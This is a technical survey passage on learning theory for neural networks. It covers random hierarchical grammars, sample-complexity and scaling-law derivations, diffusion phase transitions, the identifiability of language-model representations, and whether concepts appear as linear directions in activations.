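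The counts have to be accurate enough to show these differences. Take *m* = *v* = *C* = 8, with *s* = 2 and *L* = 3 as before. Getting from a label to the first pair of tokens takes three choices among eight expansions, so there are 8³ = 512 routes to 64 possible pairs, an average of 8 per pair. Because the rules are random, the number of routes varies between pairs by about √8, or 35 per cent of the average. A given label therefore accounts for 12.5 per cent of a pair's appearances, plus or minus about 4.4 percentage points.

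With *N* training examples, about *N*/(8 × 64) have a given label and a given first pair. For *N* = 4,096 this is 8 examples, and the sampling error is again about √8, or 35 per cent of the count. With many fewer examples, the noise hides the differences between pairs.

In general, the relative size of the differences is (*m*ᴸ/*mv*)^(−1/2) and the relative noise is (*N*/*Cmv*)^(−1/2). They are equal when

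*N* = *C m*ᴸ.

The vocabulary size cancels out. The number of possible inputs is much larger, at *C m*^((*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1)). In the example this is 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, so the learner needs only one in 4,096 of them. A fourth level would raise the number of examples needed to 32,768 and the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion. Since *d* = *s*ᴸ, the number of examples needed grows as a power of the sequence length, here the cube.

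The formula is an estimate for random rules and large *m*, *C* and *N*. It gives the point at which synonyms become detectable, but a network trained by gradient descent might not use them. Cagnetta and colleagues prove that it does in a simplified case, where a two-layer network receives only one string of *s* tokens. The first step of gradient descent changes the network's response to each string by an amount that depends only on how often the string appears with each label. With enough data, the network therefore responds to synonyms in the same way.

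### Deep and shallow networks

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on full sequences by training convolutional networks with *L* + 1 layers. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole input. They counted a task as learned once the error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. Across different values of *C*, *m*, *v* and *L*, the number of examples needed was close to *C m*ᴸ. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results.

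Two-layer networks did far worse, needing a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs even to reach 70 per cent of the error of random guessing. Deep networks had the same difficulty in a "lazy" training regime, in which the hidden layers do not learn new features.

Another test used rules that made every string equally common under every label, at every level. The data still had a tree structure, but the counts no longer showed which strings were synonyms. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90 per cent of the possible inputs, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. Hierarchical structure is therefore not enough for efficient learning unless correlations in the data reveal it.

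The team also measured how much each layer's activations changed when they replaced strings with synonyms, relative to the difference in activations between two unrelated inputs. A score of 0 means that the exchange doesn't change the layer's activations. For a four-layer network with the settings of the worked example, the scores for exchanges at all three levels of the tree fell together as the training set grew, along with the test error. Exchanges of bottom-level synonyms did not change the second layer's activations, exchanges one level up also did not change the third layer's, and so on. With other settings, the second layer's scores followed the same curve when plotted against *N*/(*C m*ᴸ).

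The layer's insensitivity to exchanges of synonyms is better evidence than a successful probe, because a layer that only copied the tokens would respond to those exchanges. This layer kept the information needed for the label and discarded the information about which expansion was chosen.

Cagnetta and colleagues also apply the formula to CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Taking *L* = 3 and *m* between 5 and 15, they estimate that a network needs roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But this is weak evidence that photographs follow the model, because *L* and *m* are guesses and the resulting range is wide.

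### Learning the tree without labels

The worked example would be impossible to learn without the labels. Its rules generate each of the 8⁸ sequences equally often, so the tokens carry no information about the tree. Unlabelled data can reveal the hidden symbols only if the rules exclude some strings, which requires *m* to be less than *v*^(*s* − 1).

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, study this case. The learner predicts the last token from the earlier ones, so the last token now plays the part of the label. It correlates most strongly with tokens that share its parent, less with those that share only a grandparent, and so on up the tree. Two strings elsewhere in the sequence are probably synonyms if they have the same correlations with the last token. To measure the correlations between tokens whose closest shared ancestor is *ℓ*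 levels up, the learner needs about

*N*_ℓ = *v m*^(2*ℓ* − 1)/(1 − *m*/*v*^(*s* − 1))

examples. Apart from the denominator, this is the number of ways to generate two such tokens. There are *v* choices for the ancestor and *m* for its expansion, followed by *m* choices on each of the two branches at every remaining level.

The table applies the theory to *v* = 32, *m* = 8, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3. The last column gives the average number of possible final tokens, given the context in the second column. With no context, this number is 32.

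| Shared ancestor | Earlier tokens in use | Examples needed | Possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| Grandparent | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| Great-grandparent | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

Cagnetta and Wyart trained small transformers with these settings. The loss fell in steps, in good qualitative agreement with the theory. In a separate test on convolutional networks, they changed either a hidden symbol or just its expansion. As the training set passed each threshold *N*_ℓ, deeper layers stopped responding to changes of expansion at the corresponding level but still responded to changes of symbol. So the networks learned higher levels only as the data grew, whereas networks trained on class labels learned all levels together.

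### From correlations to scaling laws

Real text has no such clear steps, but its correlations also weaken with distance. In the random hierarchy model, going up one level multiplies the distance between tokens by *s* and divides their correlation by *m*. The correlation at distance *t* therefore falls roughly as *t*^(−*β*), with *β* = log *m*/log *s*. A hidden Markov model with finitely many states typically gives a faster, exponential decline at long distances. For the two coins with swap probability 0.1, for example, each extra flip between two outcomes multiplies their correlation by 0.8.

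Cagnetta and Wyart found that correlations between characters in a collection of lines from Shakespeare fall with distance as a power law, with an exponent *β* of about 1.4. Sampling noise falls as *N*^(−1/2), where *N* is the amount of text, so the longest distance at which correlations are detectable should grow as *N*^(1/2.8). Ten times as much text would extend it by a factor of about 2.3. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers with different context lengths on Shakespeare and on Wikipedia articles. As predicted, those with short contexts stopped improving at smaller training set sizes than those with long contexts.

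Language models' test loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern known as a scaling law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two properties of the text. The first is *β*. The second is how fast the conditional entropy of the next token, *H*ₙ, falls as the number of earlier tokens *n* grows:

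*H*ₙ − *H*_∞ ∝ *n*^(−*γ*),

where *H*_∞ is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context. With *N* training tokens, a model can use context up to a distance of about *N*^(1/(2*β*)). Putting this distance into the formula for *H*ₙ gives

loss − *H*_∞ ∝ *N*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)).

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use tokens within this distance, so that most of the remaining loss comes from context it can't yet use. If it learns more slowly, the slower rate sets the exponent.

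The team tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained separate transformers on samples of different sizes and measured how fast the loss fell.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| *β* | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 training sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
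| Measured, widest range of sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predicted errors are standard errors, and the measured ranges are 95 per cent intervals. The TinyStories prediction implies that ten times as much text reduces the loss above *H*_∞ by about 35 per cent. The predictions are good, especially since nobody fitted them to the measured exponents. But on TinyStories the measured exponent drifts down as larger training sets are included, perhaps because the useful context then approaches the transformers' maximum context length.

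The two properties are also hard to measure. Long contexts rarely repeat, so Cagnetta and colleagues could not estimate *H*ₙ by counting them and used the losses of trained models instead. Several architectures gave similar values of *γ*, which suggests that it is a property of the text, but for WikiText the central estimate is based on only three points. The correlations in WikiText also follow two power laws, and the team used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens.

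A second prediction is that the losses for different context lengths follow one curve after rescaling by *β* and *γ*. They mostly did, but for a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with *β* at about 0.65. With that value, the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, while the model's actual scaling was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

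The theory may not hold for every network or at every scale. According to the 2026 paper, convolutional networks can do better than the theory predicts on synthetic hierarchical data because they apply the same filters at every position. The experiments on text covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

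The formula contains no hidden symbols. If models learned quickly enough, it would apply to any text with these two power laws, whether or not a tree produced the text. The results therefore support the idea that more data lets a model use longer contexts, but they don't show that the model represents a hierarchy.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise, offer a more direct test of hierarchy in natural data. They can generate an image by starting from pure noise, but Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, started from real photographs, added some noise, and had the model remove it. With a little noise, only details changed. At about half the full noising time, the new image suddenly became likely to show a different kind of object, although it often kept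 small parts of the original. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and one car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

To measure this, the researchers fed 10,000 original images and their altered versions to an image classifier and compared its activations layer by layer. The similarity between original and altered images dropped sharply in the output layer at the transition. It declined gradually in the early layers, which respond to small local features, and was highest there after the transition.

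The random hierarchy model predicts both patterns. Suppose noise leaves an observer who knows the rules with an average probability *p* for the true symbol at each position on one level. Averaged over random rules, the probability for the true symbol one level up is

*p*′ = [*p*ˢ + *f*(1 − *p*ˢ)(*m* − 1)/(*mv* − 1)] / [*p*ˢ + *f*(1 − *p*ˢ)],

where *f* = *m*/*v*^(*s* − 1) is the share of strings that the rules allow. All *s* symbols are right with probability *p*ˢ. The observer can discard any wrong string that the rules do not allow, and a few of the others are synonyms that still lead to the right parent.

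For *v* = 32, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2, *f* is 1/4. Over the next three levels, a starting probability of *p* = 0.5 rises to 0.58, 0.68 and 0.78, while one of 0.2 falls to 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09. The threshold is about 0.29, so in a tall tree a small change in noise can turn near certainty about the class into a guess. The lower symbols change gradually because the noisy tokens still give direct evidence about them.

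This transition requires *sf* to be less than 1. If each symbol has a small chance *e* of being wrong, a string contains an error with probability about *se*. The rules allow only a fraction *f* of the wrong strings, so the error one level up is about *sfe*. If *sf* is less than 1, the rules correct small errors on the way up the tree. If it is more than 1, errors grow, and in a tall tree any noise makes the class unrecoverable.

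Diffusion can also produce a sudden change of class on data that has several separate clusters but no hierarchy. Sclocchi and colleagues argue that such simple models of data do not reproduce the other results, including the survival of low-level parts. However, their evidence that those parts survive depends on the classifier's early layers.

In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) derived a further prediction that can be tested on text without a classifier. When a hidden symbol changes, many of the tokens below it change together. Near the class transition, changes reach higher symbols, so the blocks of tokens that change together should be largest there. The researchers measure the average block size by summing the correlations between changes at all pairs of positions, then dividing by the sum of each position's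 correlation with itself. The result is 1 if tokens change independently, and 4 if they change together in independent blocks of four.

On synthetic data from the random hierarchy model, this measure peaked at the class transition. The team then hid some of the tokens in WikiText passages and had a text diffusion model fill them in. Changes were correlated over the longest distance when an intermediate fraction of the tokens was hidden. Results on image patches also agreed qualitatively with the theory. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the peak for images at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time and identifies it with the class transition.

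These tests suggest that natural text and images have latents that affect large regions at once. They are weaker evidence that these latents form a tree, because correlated regions also grow near phase transitions in physical systems that have no tree. Sclocchi and colleagues also mention a multiscale description of images whose graph is not tree-like.

### Variable trees and context

The random hierarchy model leaves out much of the structure of language. In the model, every symbol has the same number of children, all expansions are equally likely, and no string is ambiguous. In real sentences, phrases vary in length, and a reader has to work out where each one ends. In "the complex houses families", for example, "the complex houses" looks like a noun phrase until the last word shows that "houses" is a verb.

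In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol expand into two or three lower symbols. With three levels, a sequence can have from 8 to 27 tokens. The string "a b c" might come from one symbol, or "a b" might come from one symbol while "c" belongs to the next. The learner therefore has to find the boundaries as well as the synonyms.

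Their learning algorithm measures how adjacent pairs and triples correlate with the class label, groups those with similar correlations, and uses the groups to infer the next level up. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary. Tests on deep convolutional networks and transformers confirmed the predicted growth. If the rules allow too many strings, whole sequences can fit several labels, and even a learner given the rules can't always identify the correct one.

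This extension handles variable tree shapes and some ambiguity, but every token is still the same number of levels below the label, and all rules with the same expansion size are equally likely. The 2026 scaling theory uses direct measurements of the text instead of assumptions about the rules, so it can't identify the hidden symbols.

Neither paper adds context dependence. In a context-free grammar, how a symbol expands can't depend on its neighbours. If a story has a character called Anna, she should keep that name in every chapter. A context-free grammar can ensure this only by including the name in the hidden symbols above the chapters, which requires a separate version of each symbol for every possible name. Cagnetta and Wyart say context-free rules describe most, but not all, of the syntax of natural languages, and leave the rest to future work.

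They also cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical rule. Neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

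## What two language models with the same predictions must share

Researchers can check a model against the true latents when they generate the data themselves. They can't do this with ordinary text, but they can compare language models with one another and ask whether two models that make the same predictions must also have the same representations. This is a question about statistical identifiability, so even a positive answer would not show that either model has learned the latents behind the text.

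### Equal predictions fix the vectors up to a linear map

A language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a context vector *f*(*x*), which is its last layer of activations. It also stores a vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y* in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

P(*y* | *x*) = e^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ_y′ e^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′)).

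Here are two models with two-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of three tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Context 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| "rain" | (1, 0) | (½, 0) |
| "sun" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "snow" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Model B doubles the first coordinate of every context vector and halves the first coordinate of every token vector. This leaves the dot products unchanged, so the predictions are the same. In context 1, both models give "rain", "sun" and "snow" probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and in context 2 they give 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. But the cosine between the two context vectors is 0 in model A and (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 in model B.

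Any invertible linear map of the context vectors can be hidden in this way, as Hong's analysis of the last layer showed. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that nothing else can be, provided the token vectors are diverse enough. The proof is close to the earlier one for class labels, with a second model in place of the true latents. The log odds between two tokens, *y* and *y*₀, are *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)), so if a second model, *f*′ and *g*′, makes the same predictions, then

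*f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)) = *f*′(*x*)·(*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)).

In the example, let *y*₀ be "snow". Taking "rain" as *y* gives *f*₁ = *f*₁′/2, and taking "sun" gives *f*₂ = *f*₂′. With *m* dimensions, take *m* such token differences and make them the columns of a matrix *L* for one model and *L*′ for the other. Then *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*), and if both matrices are invertible,

*f*′(*x*) = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*).

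The same matrix works for every context, so the two sets of context vectors are linear maps of each other.

The diversity condition requires these matrices to be invertible, which takes at least *m* + 1 tokens. Large vocabularies easily meet this minimum. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. Small synthetic processes often have too few tokens. Shai and colleagues' process with two random bits has only two tokens, so its predictions determine only one coordinate of the last layer. This is why a transformer can predict that process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

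Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models match the theorem. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the models' vectors correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if the two sets of vectors are linear maps of each other. In networks trained on image patches, the mean correlation rose with training time, amount of data and network width. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found much higher correlations between last layers than between earlier ones. This fits the theorem but isn't a strict test, because the four models have different dimensions and don't make identical predictions.

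### Which readings survive

If an invertible linear map relates the last layers of two models, so that *f*′ = *Af*, every linear probe on one has an equivalent on the other. A probe on the first model computes *w*·*f*(*x*) + *b*, and a probe on the second with weights (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*w* and the same *b* gives exactly the same output. For example, a probe that adds the two coordinates has weights (1, 1) in model A and (½, 1) in model B. A variable that is linearly decodable from one model's last layer is therefore equally decodable from the other's, though each model needs its own probe. A training penalty on large weights can make decodability unequal, because it may favour one set of coordinates. The linear map also preserves midpoints and parallel lines.

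Two models with the same predictions can differ in the lengths of their vectors and in the angles and distances between them. Suppose a third context has the vector (−½, 1) in model A. It is 1.5 from context 1, while context 2 is 2 from context 1, so the third context is context 1's nearest neighbour. In model B the third context has the vector (−1, 1) and is 3 from context 1, so context 2 is now nearer. Researchers often treat two texts as similar if their vectors have a high cosine. This may work well in practice, but the model's predictions don't determine the cosine, so the method needs other support, such as evidence that training favours particular coordinates.

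### Linear properties in all equivalent models or in none

Two models can make the same predictions even if they have different numbers of dimensions or fail the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to these cases. It splits each context vector into a part that affects the predictions and a part that doesn't. Two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts that affect predictions are related by linear maps that preserve the dot products. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. In the earlier coin example, the running total of heads minus tails is in the part that doesn't affect predictions, so a model with the same predictions might store it differently or not at all.

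Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties equivalent models must share. Take a text *s* followed by a question *q*, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if the context vector after the question is a linear function of the vector before it, plus a shift:

*f*(*s*, *q*) = *A*_q *f*(*s*) + *a*_q.

The equation only has to hold in the directions that matter for the answer. The log odds of "yes" against "no" are then

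(*g*(yes) − *g*(no))·(*A*_q *f*(*s*) + *a*_q),

which is a linear function of *f*(*s*). A linear probe on the text's own vector can therefore predict how the model would answer, before anyone adds the question.

The theorem is that if this property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, then either all models with the same predictions have it or none do. The same goes for the linear probe. If the property depends on the other parts, models with the same predictions may differ in whether they have it.

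Parallel differences between token vectors are a similar case. Researchers have noticed that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is often nearly parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects predictions, two such differences are parallel exactly when

log [P(easy | *x*)/P(easiest | *x*)] = *β* log [P(lucky | *x*)/P(luckiest | *x*)]

in every context, for some fixed non-zero *β*. The parallel lines therefore reflect a regularity in the predictions. This offers a possible explanation of why so many language models have the same linear structure, since models that fit the same text would all pick up its regularities. It doesn't explain why text has them. (The next section covers directions for concepts in more detail.)

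The theorem applies to real models only approximately. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, but some strings never occur in real text, so a model with a softmax output cannot match the text's distribution exactly. The theorem also assumes that the models share a vocabulary.

### When predictions are close but not equal

Two separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over contexts:

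KL = Σ_y P(*y* | *x*) log [P(*y* | *x*)/P′(*y* | *x*)].

The KL divergence between two models can be small even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's context vectors into the other's. Suppose there are four tokens and four contexts, and a different token nearly always follows each context. Model A's token vectors lie around a circle of radius *ρ* in the order cat, dog, car, bus. Model B's are in the order cat, car, dog, bus. In both models, each context vector has length 1 and points toward the vector of the token that nearly always follows that context.

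| *ρ* | Probability of the right token | KL divergence (nats) | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 14.1 |

As the radius *ρ* grows, the probability that both models assign to the right token approaches 1, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. But no linear map connects their context vectors. The vectors for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions in model A and are at right angles in model B, and a linear map from A to B would keep them opposite. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 at every radius.

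The models differ in which wrong tokens are least likely. After the "cat" context with *ρ* = 10, model A gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while model B gives it about 1 in 500 million. The KL divergence weights each difference by the token's probability, so this one adds little to the total. But the logits of unlikely tokens are as informative about the context vector as those of likely ones.

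This is a small version of a construction by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), who prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations stay far from linearly related. In their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the token vectors grew, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001 or less. So two classifiers can both have almost no training error and still have very different representations.

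An experiment with trained networks partly illustrates the effect. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, with two-dimensional representations, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The illustration is only partial because the networks' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. In separate simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

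Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a different measure gives a guarantee. Shift each model's logits so that they add up to zero in every context, and call the resulting lists *u*(*x*) and *u*′(*x*). The squared logit distance is

*d*² = average of |*u*(*x*) − *u*′(*x*)|²,

which counts every token equally. The mean canonical correlation between the context vectors is then at least

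1 − *d*²/(*mμ*),

where *m* is the number of dimensions and *μ* is the variance of the logits along the least variable of the *m* directions in which they vary. The reason is that logits are linear functions of the context vector. If they nearly agree, the equations in Roeder and colleagues' proof hold with small errors. In the circle example, *d*² is 2*ρ*² and *μ* is *ρ*², so the bound is zero at every radius and guarantees nothing, as it should.

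A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every token has a probability of at least *τ* in both models. The bound is

*d*² ≤ (4 log² *τ*/*τ*) × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, *τ* is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 nats would guarantee only that *d*² is below about 234,000, which is useless in practice.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's predictions. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on computer-generated pictures of birds to recognise 33 classes and 33 values of attributes such as crest colour. They then trained students to match the teacher's class predictions and measured whether linear probes could read the attributes.

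| | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching by KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching by squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained to match its teacher by KL divergence did better than the teacher on the classes but was barely above chance (0.03) on the attributes. But the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from easier training rather than from the choice of measure. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models. They also warn that a teacher's logits for very unlikely tokens may be noise, which a student would copy.

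These results don't show that models trained by cross-entropy usually have different representations. Some studies find strong linear similarity in practice, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something besides the loss may cause this similarity, such as the early phase of training.

### Earlier layers

Researchers often probe layers well before the last one, where the representation still has to pass through a nonlinear network to reach the output. For these layers, Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result, which they call near-identifiability. A representation is *ε*-nearly identifiable if, for any two models that minimise the loss, with representations *f* and *f*′, some allowed map *h* brings *h*(*f*′(*x*)) within *ε* of *f*(*x*) for essentially all inputs *x*.

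Call the network up to the chosen layer the encoder and the rest the decoder. Suppose that training fixes the final outputs, and that the decoder preserves distances exactly. Two encoders that lead to the same outputs must then place any two inputs equally far apart, so their representations can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the decoder instead stretches or shrinks distances locally by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, the error is

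*ε* = *c*Δ√(2*L* + *L*²),

where *c* and Δ do not depend on the model.

The assumption rules out the stretch from model A to model B, because a decoder that undid it would have to halve distances in one direction. But the error grows quickly when *L* is small. It is 0.14*c*Δ if the decoder distorts distances by 1 per cent, and 0.46*c*Δ if it distorts them by 10 per cent. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that many popular training techniques push networks towards it.

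If the representations have independent, non-Gaussian components, linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity, and the error stays small if *ε* was small. In the team's experiments, pretrained models were nearly identifiable, and ICA removed the linear differences between them. Changing the settings and regularisation of simple autoencoders changed the size of the error as the theory predicts.

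To conclude that the representation matches the true latents, we must further assume that the process generating the data also nearly preserves distances. This assumption restricts the mixing function, so the impossibility theorem for disentanglement without labels does not apply. On several benchmarks with known factors, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with some of the best existing methods. In a large model of cell microscopy images, ICA separated biological variation from differences between experimental batches, which helped the model generalise better. These results suggest that the assumption is reasonable for some images, but nobody has shown that it holds for text.

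### What masked training cannot detect

Some models learn by filling in hidden parts of a text or image instead of predicting the next token. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) study when a small loss on this task means that the model has learned the right distribution over whole sequences. They find that a model can have a small loss and still be wrong about how common the different kinds of data are, a failure they call mode blindness.

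Suppose half of all documents are code and half are prose. A model has the correct distribution within each kind but assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to code. By Bayes' rule, its odds on code are then 9 times the correct odds, whatever words are visible. When every word is hidden, the model gives code a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, which raises its average log loss by 0.51 nats. When the visible words identify the kind of document with odds of a million to one, the increase is only about 0.000004 nats, even though the model's distribution over documents is as wrong as before.

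The KL divergence between the two distributions over documents splits into two parts, the mismatch in the visible words and the mismatch in the hidden words given the visible ones. Masked training measures only the mismatch in the hidden words. Cai and Shi prove that, for errors in how common each kind is, the extra loss is proportional (within constant factors) to

(KL divergence between the true and believed shares) × (average of *β*(1 − *β*)),

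where *β* is the probability of one kind given the visible words, and the average covers all documents and masks. If training always leaves enough words visible to reveal the kind of document, this average can shrink exponentially as the number of visible words grows.

Training can fix this by sometimes hiding nearly the whole sequence, which is enough to recover the shares if they are the only error. To guarantee that a small loss limits every possible error in the distribution, training must sometimes hide the whole sequence. Cai and Shi confirmed these predictions with exact calculations and gradient descent on models where only the shares could vary. Their theory assumes that a model's answers for different masks all come from one joint distribution, but this need not hold for real masked models.

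A next-token model does better in principle, because it also has to predict the opening words without any context. Its extra loss over a whole document adds up to the full 0.51 nats, but in a 1,000-token document that is only about 0.0005 nats per token. Two models with very similar average losses may therefore still disagree substantially about how common code is. A model can use a latent correctly within each document and still have the wrong distribution for it.

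### Do models converge on one representation of the world?

The theorems so far compare models trained on the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced the data.

Their argument relies on how often things occur together. Under suitable conditions, a contrastive network learns vectors whose dot products measure how much more often two observations *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance:

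*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*)/(P(*a*)P(*b*))] + constant.

For example, suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, people carry umbrellas on 10 per cent, and both happen on 8 per cent. The ratio is 0.08/(0.2 × 0.1) = 4. If each event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one word, the ratio is also 4 for the images and for the words. A network trained on images and another trained on text would therefore learn the same dot products, which determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

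The one-to-one correspondence is the weak point, because photographs and sentences both leave things out. Writers, for example, skip what they consider obvious. If they rarely mention umbrellas when they write about rain, the ratio in text will be lower than 4. Two models may then fit their own data perfectly and still have different dot products.

How similar two models appear depends on the measure. Nielsen and colleagues' 2026 paper notes that Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures, but stronger alignment when they compared which items were nearest neighbours in each model. Linear maps can change nearest neighbours, as the third context in the first example showed. Equal predictions therefore don't guarantee that two models share nearest neighbours, and when they do, it needs another explanation.

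Comparing predictions directly avoids this problem. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures the distance between two contexts by how much a model's next-token probabilities differ between them. This is the Fisher–Rao distance, which for distributions *p* and *q* is 2 arccos Σ√(*pq*), up to a choice of scale. The distance between contexts 1 and 2 in the first example is the same in both models, about 0.8, because it does not depend on the coordinates of the activations.

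Picozzi computed these distances for ten language models of several architectures, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and checked whether the models ranked pairs of contexts in the same order. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers and 0.61 for those in the last layer. A linear probe for eight semantic categories, trained on one model, had an accuracy of 0.66 on other models, compared with 0.72 on the original model and 0.125 by chance.

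Much of the agreement in predictions is unsurprising, since accurate models of the same text must make similar predictions. For pairs of models with the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), Picozzi derives a lower bound on the rank correlation from how close their predictions are. The bounds ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, and the actual correlations from 0.76 to 0.83. The agreement between activations is weaker, but it is more interesting because similar predictions don't require it.

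The models may agree because developers collect much of their training text from the same websites, in which case the models could resemble one another without resembling the world. Picozzi's results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the models merely share counts of short word sequences. At least 98 per cent of the agreement in predictions remained after controlling for the best predictor based on such counts.

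But another of his experiments supports the broader objection. He trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies and the same entropy but different rules for the next token. The distances between contexts changed with the language almost exactly as the rules implied, and differed little between architectures, so the training distribution determined what the networks had in common. Two models trained on the same distorted sample of the world should therefore share the distortion, much as everyone who wrongly assumed that the two kinds of coin were equally common got the same wrong answer.

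Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the world shapes the data, and that models trained on different kinds of data also agree. Picozzi compared two language models with a vision model trained without any language. The rank correlation between the language models' distances and the vision model's was 0.39, and 84 per cent of the association remained after he controlled for how often words occur together in text. Shared training text can't explain this result directly. But the correlation is moderate, and shared human interests could account for part of it, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about.

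## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

If two language models make the same predictions, differences between vectors that are parallel in one model are also parallel in the other, though their lengths and the angles between them may not match. Many of the parallel differences that researchers have found correspond to concepts. In word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent a concept as a direction. Its supporters also point out that linear probes can detect many concepts in a network's activations, and that adding a concept's direction to a language model's activations can change its output, for example from a false answer to a true one.

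### Why training makes the steps parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) derives such directions from a simple latent variable model, in which the latents are binary concepts that may depend on one another. Each token corresponds to one combination of values for all the concepts. A context fixes some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. A context affects the next token only through the values it fixes.

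Suppose the vocabulary is "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and that gender is independent of royalty. As before, a token's logit is the dot product of the context vector *f*(*x*) and the token vector *g*(*y*). The first theorem assumes that the model has learned the correct log odds for gender in every context that leaves gender open. Then

*f*(*x*)·(*g*(queen) − *g*(king)) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(woman) − *g*(man)) = log [P(female)/P(male)].

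The two steps have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so any difference between the steps is orthogonal to all of these vectors.

Contexts that determine the next word's gender need a separate argument. If the next word must be female, "king" has probability zero. A softmax can only approach zero as the gap between logits grows without limit, so training never reaches an end point, and the direction in which the vectors grow depends on gradient descent.

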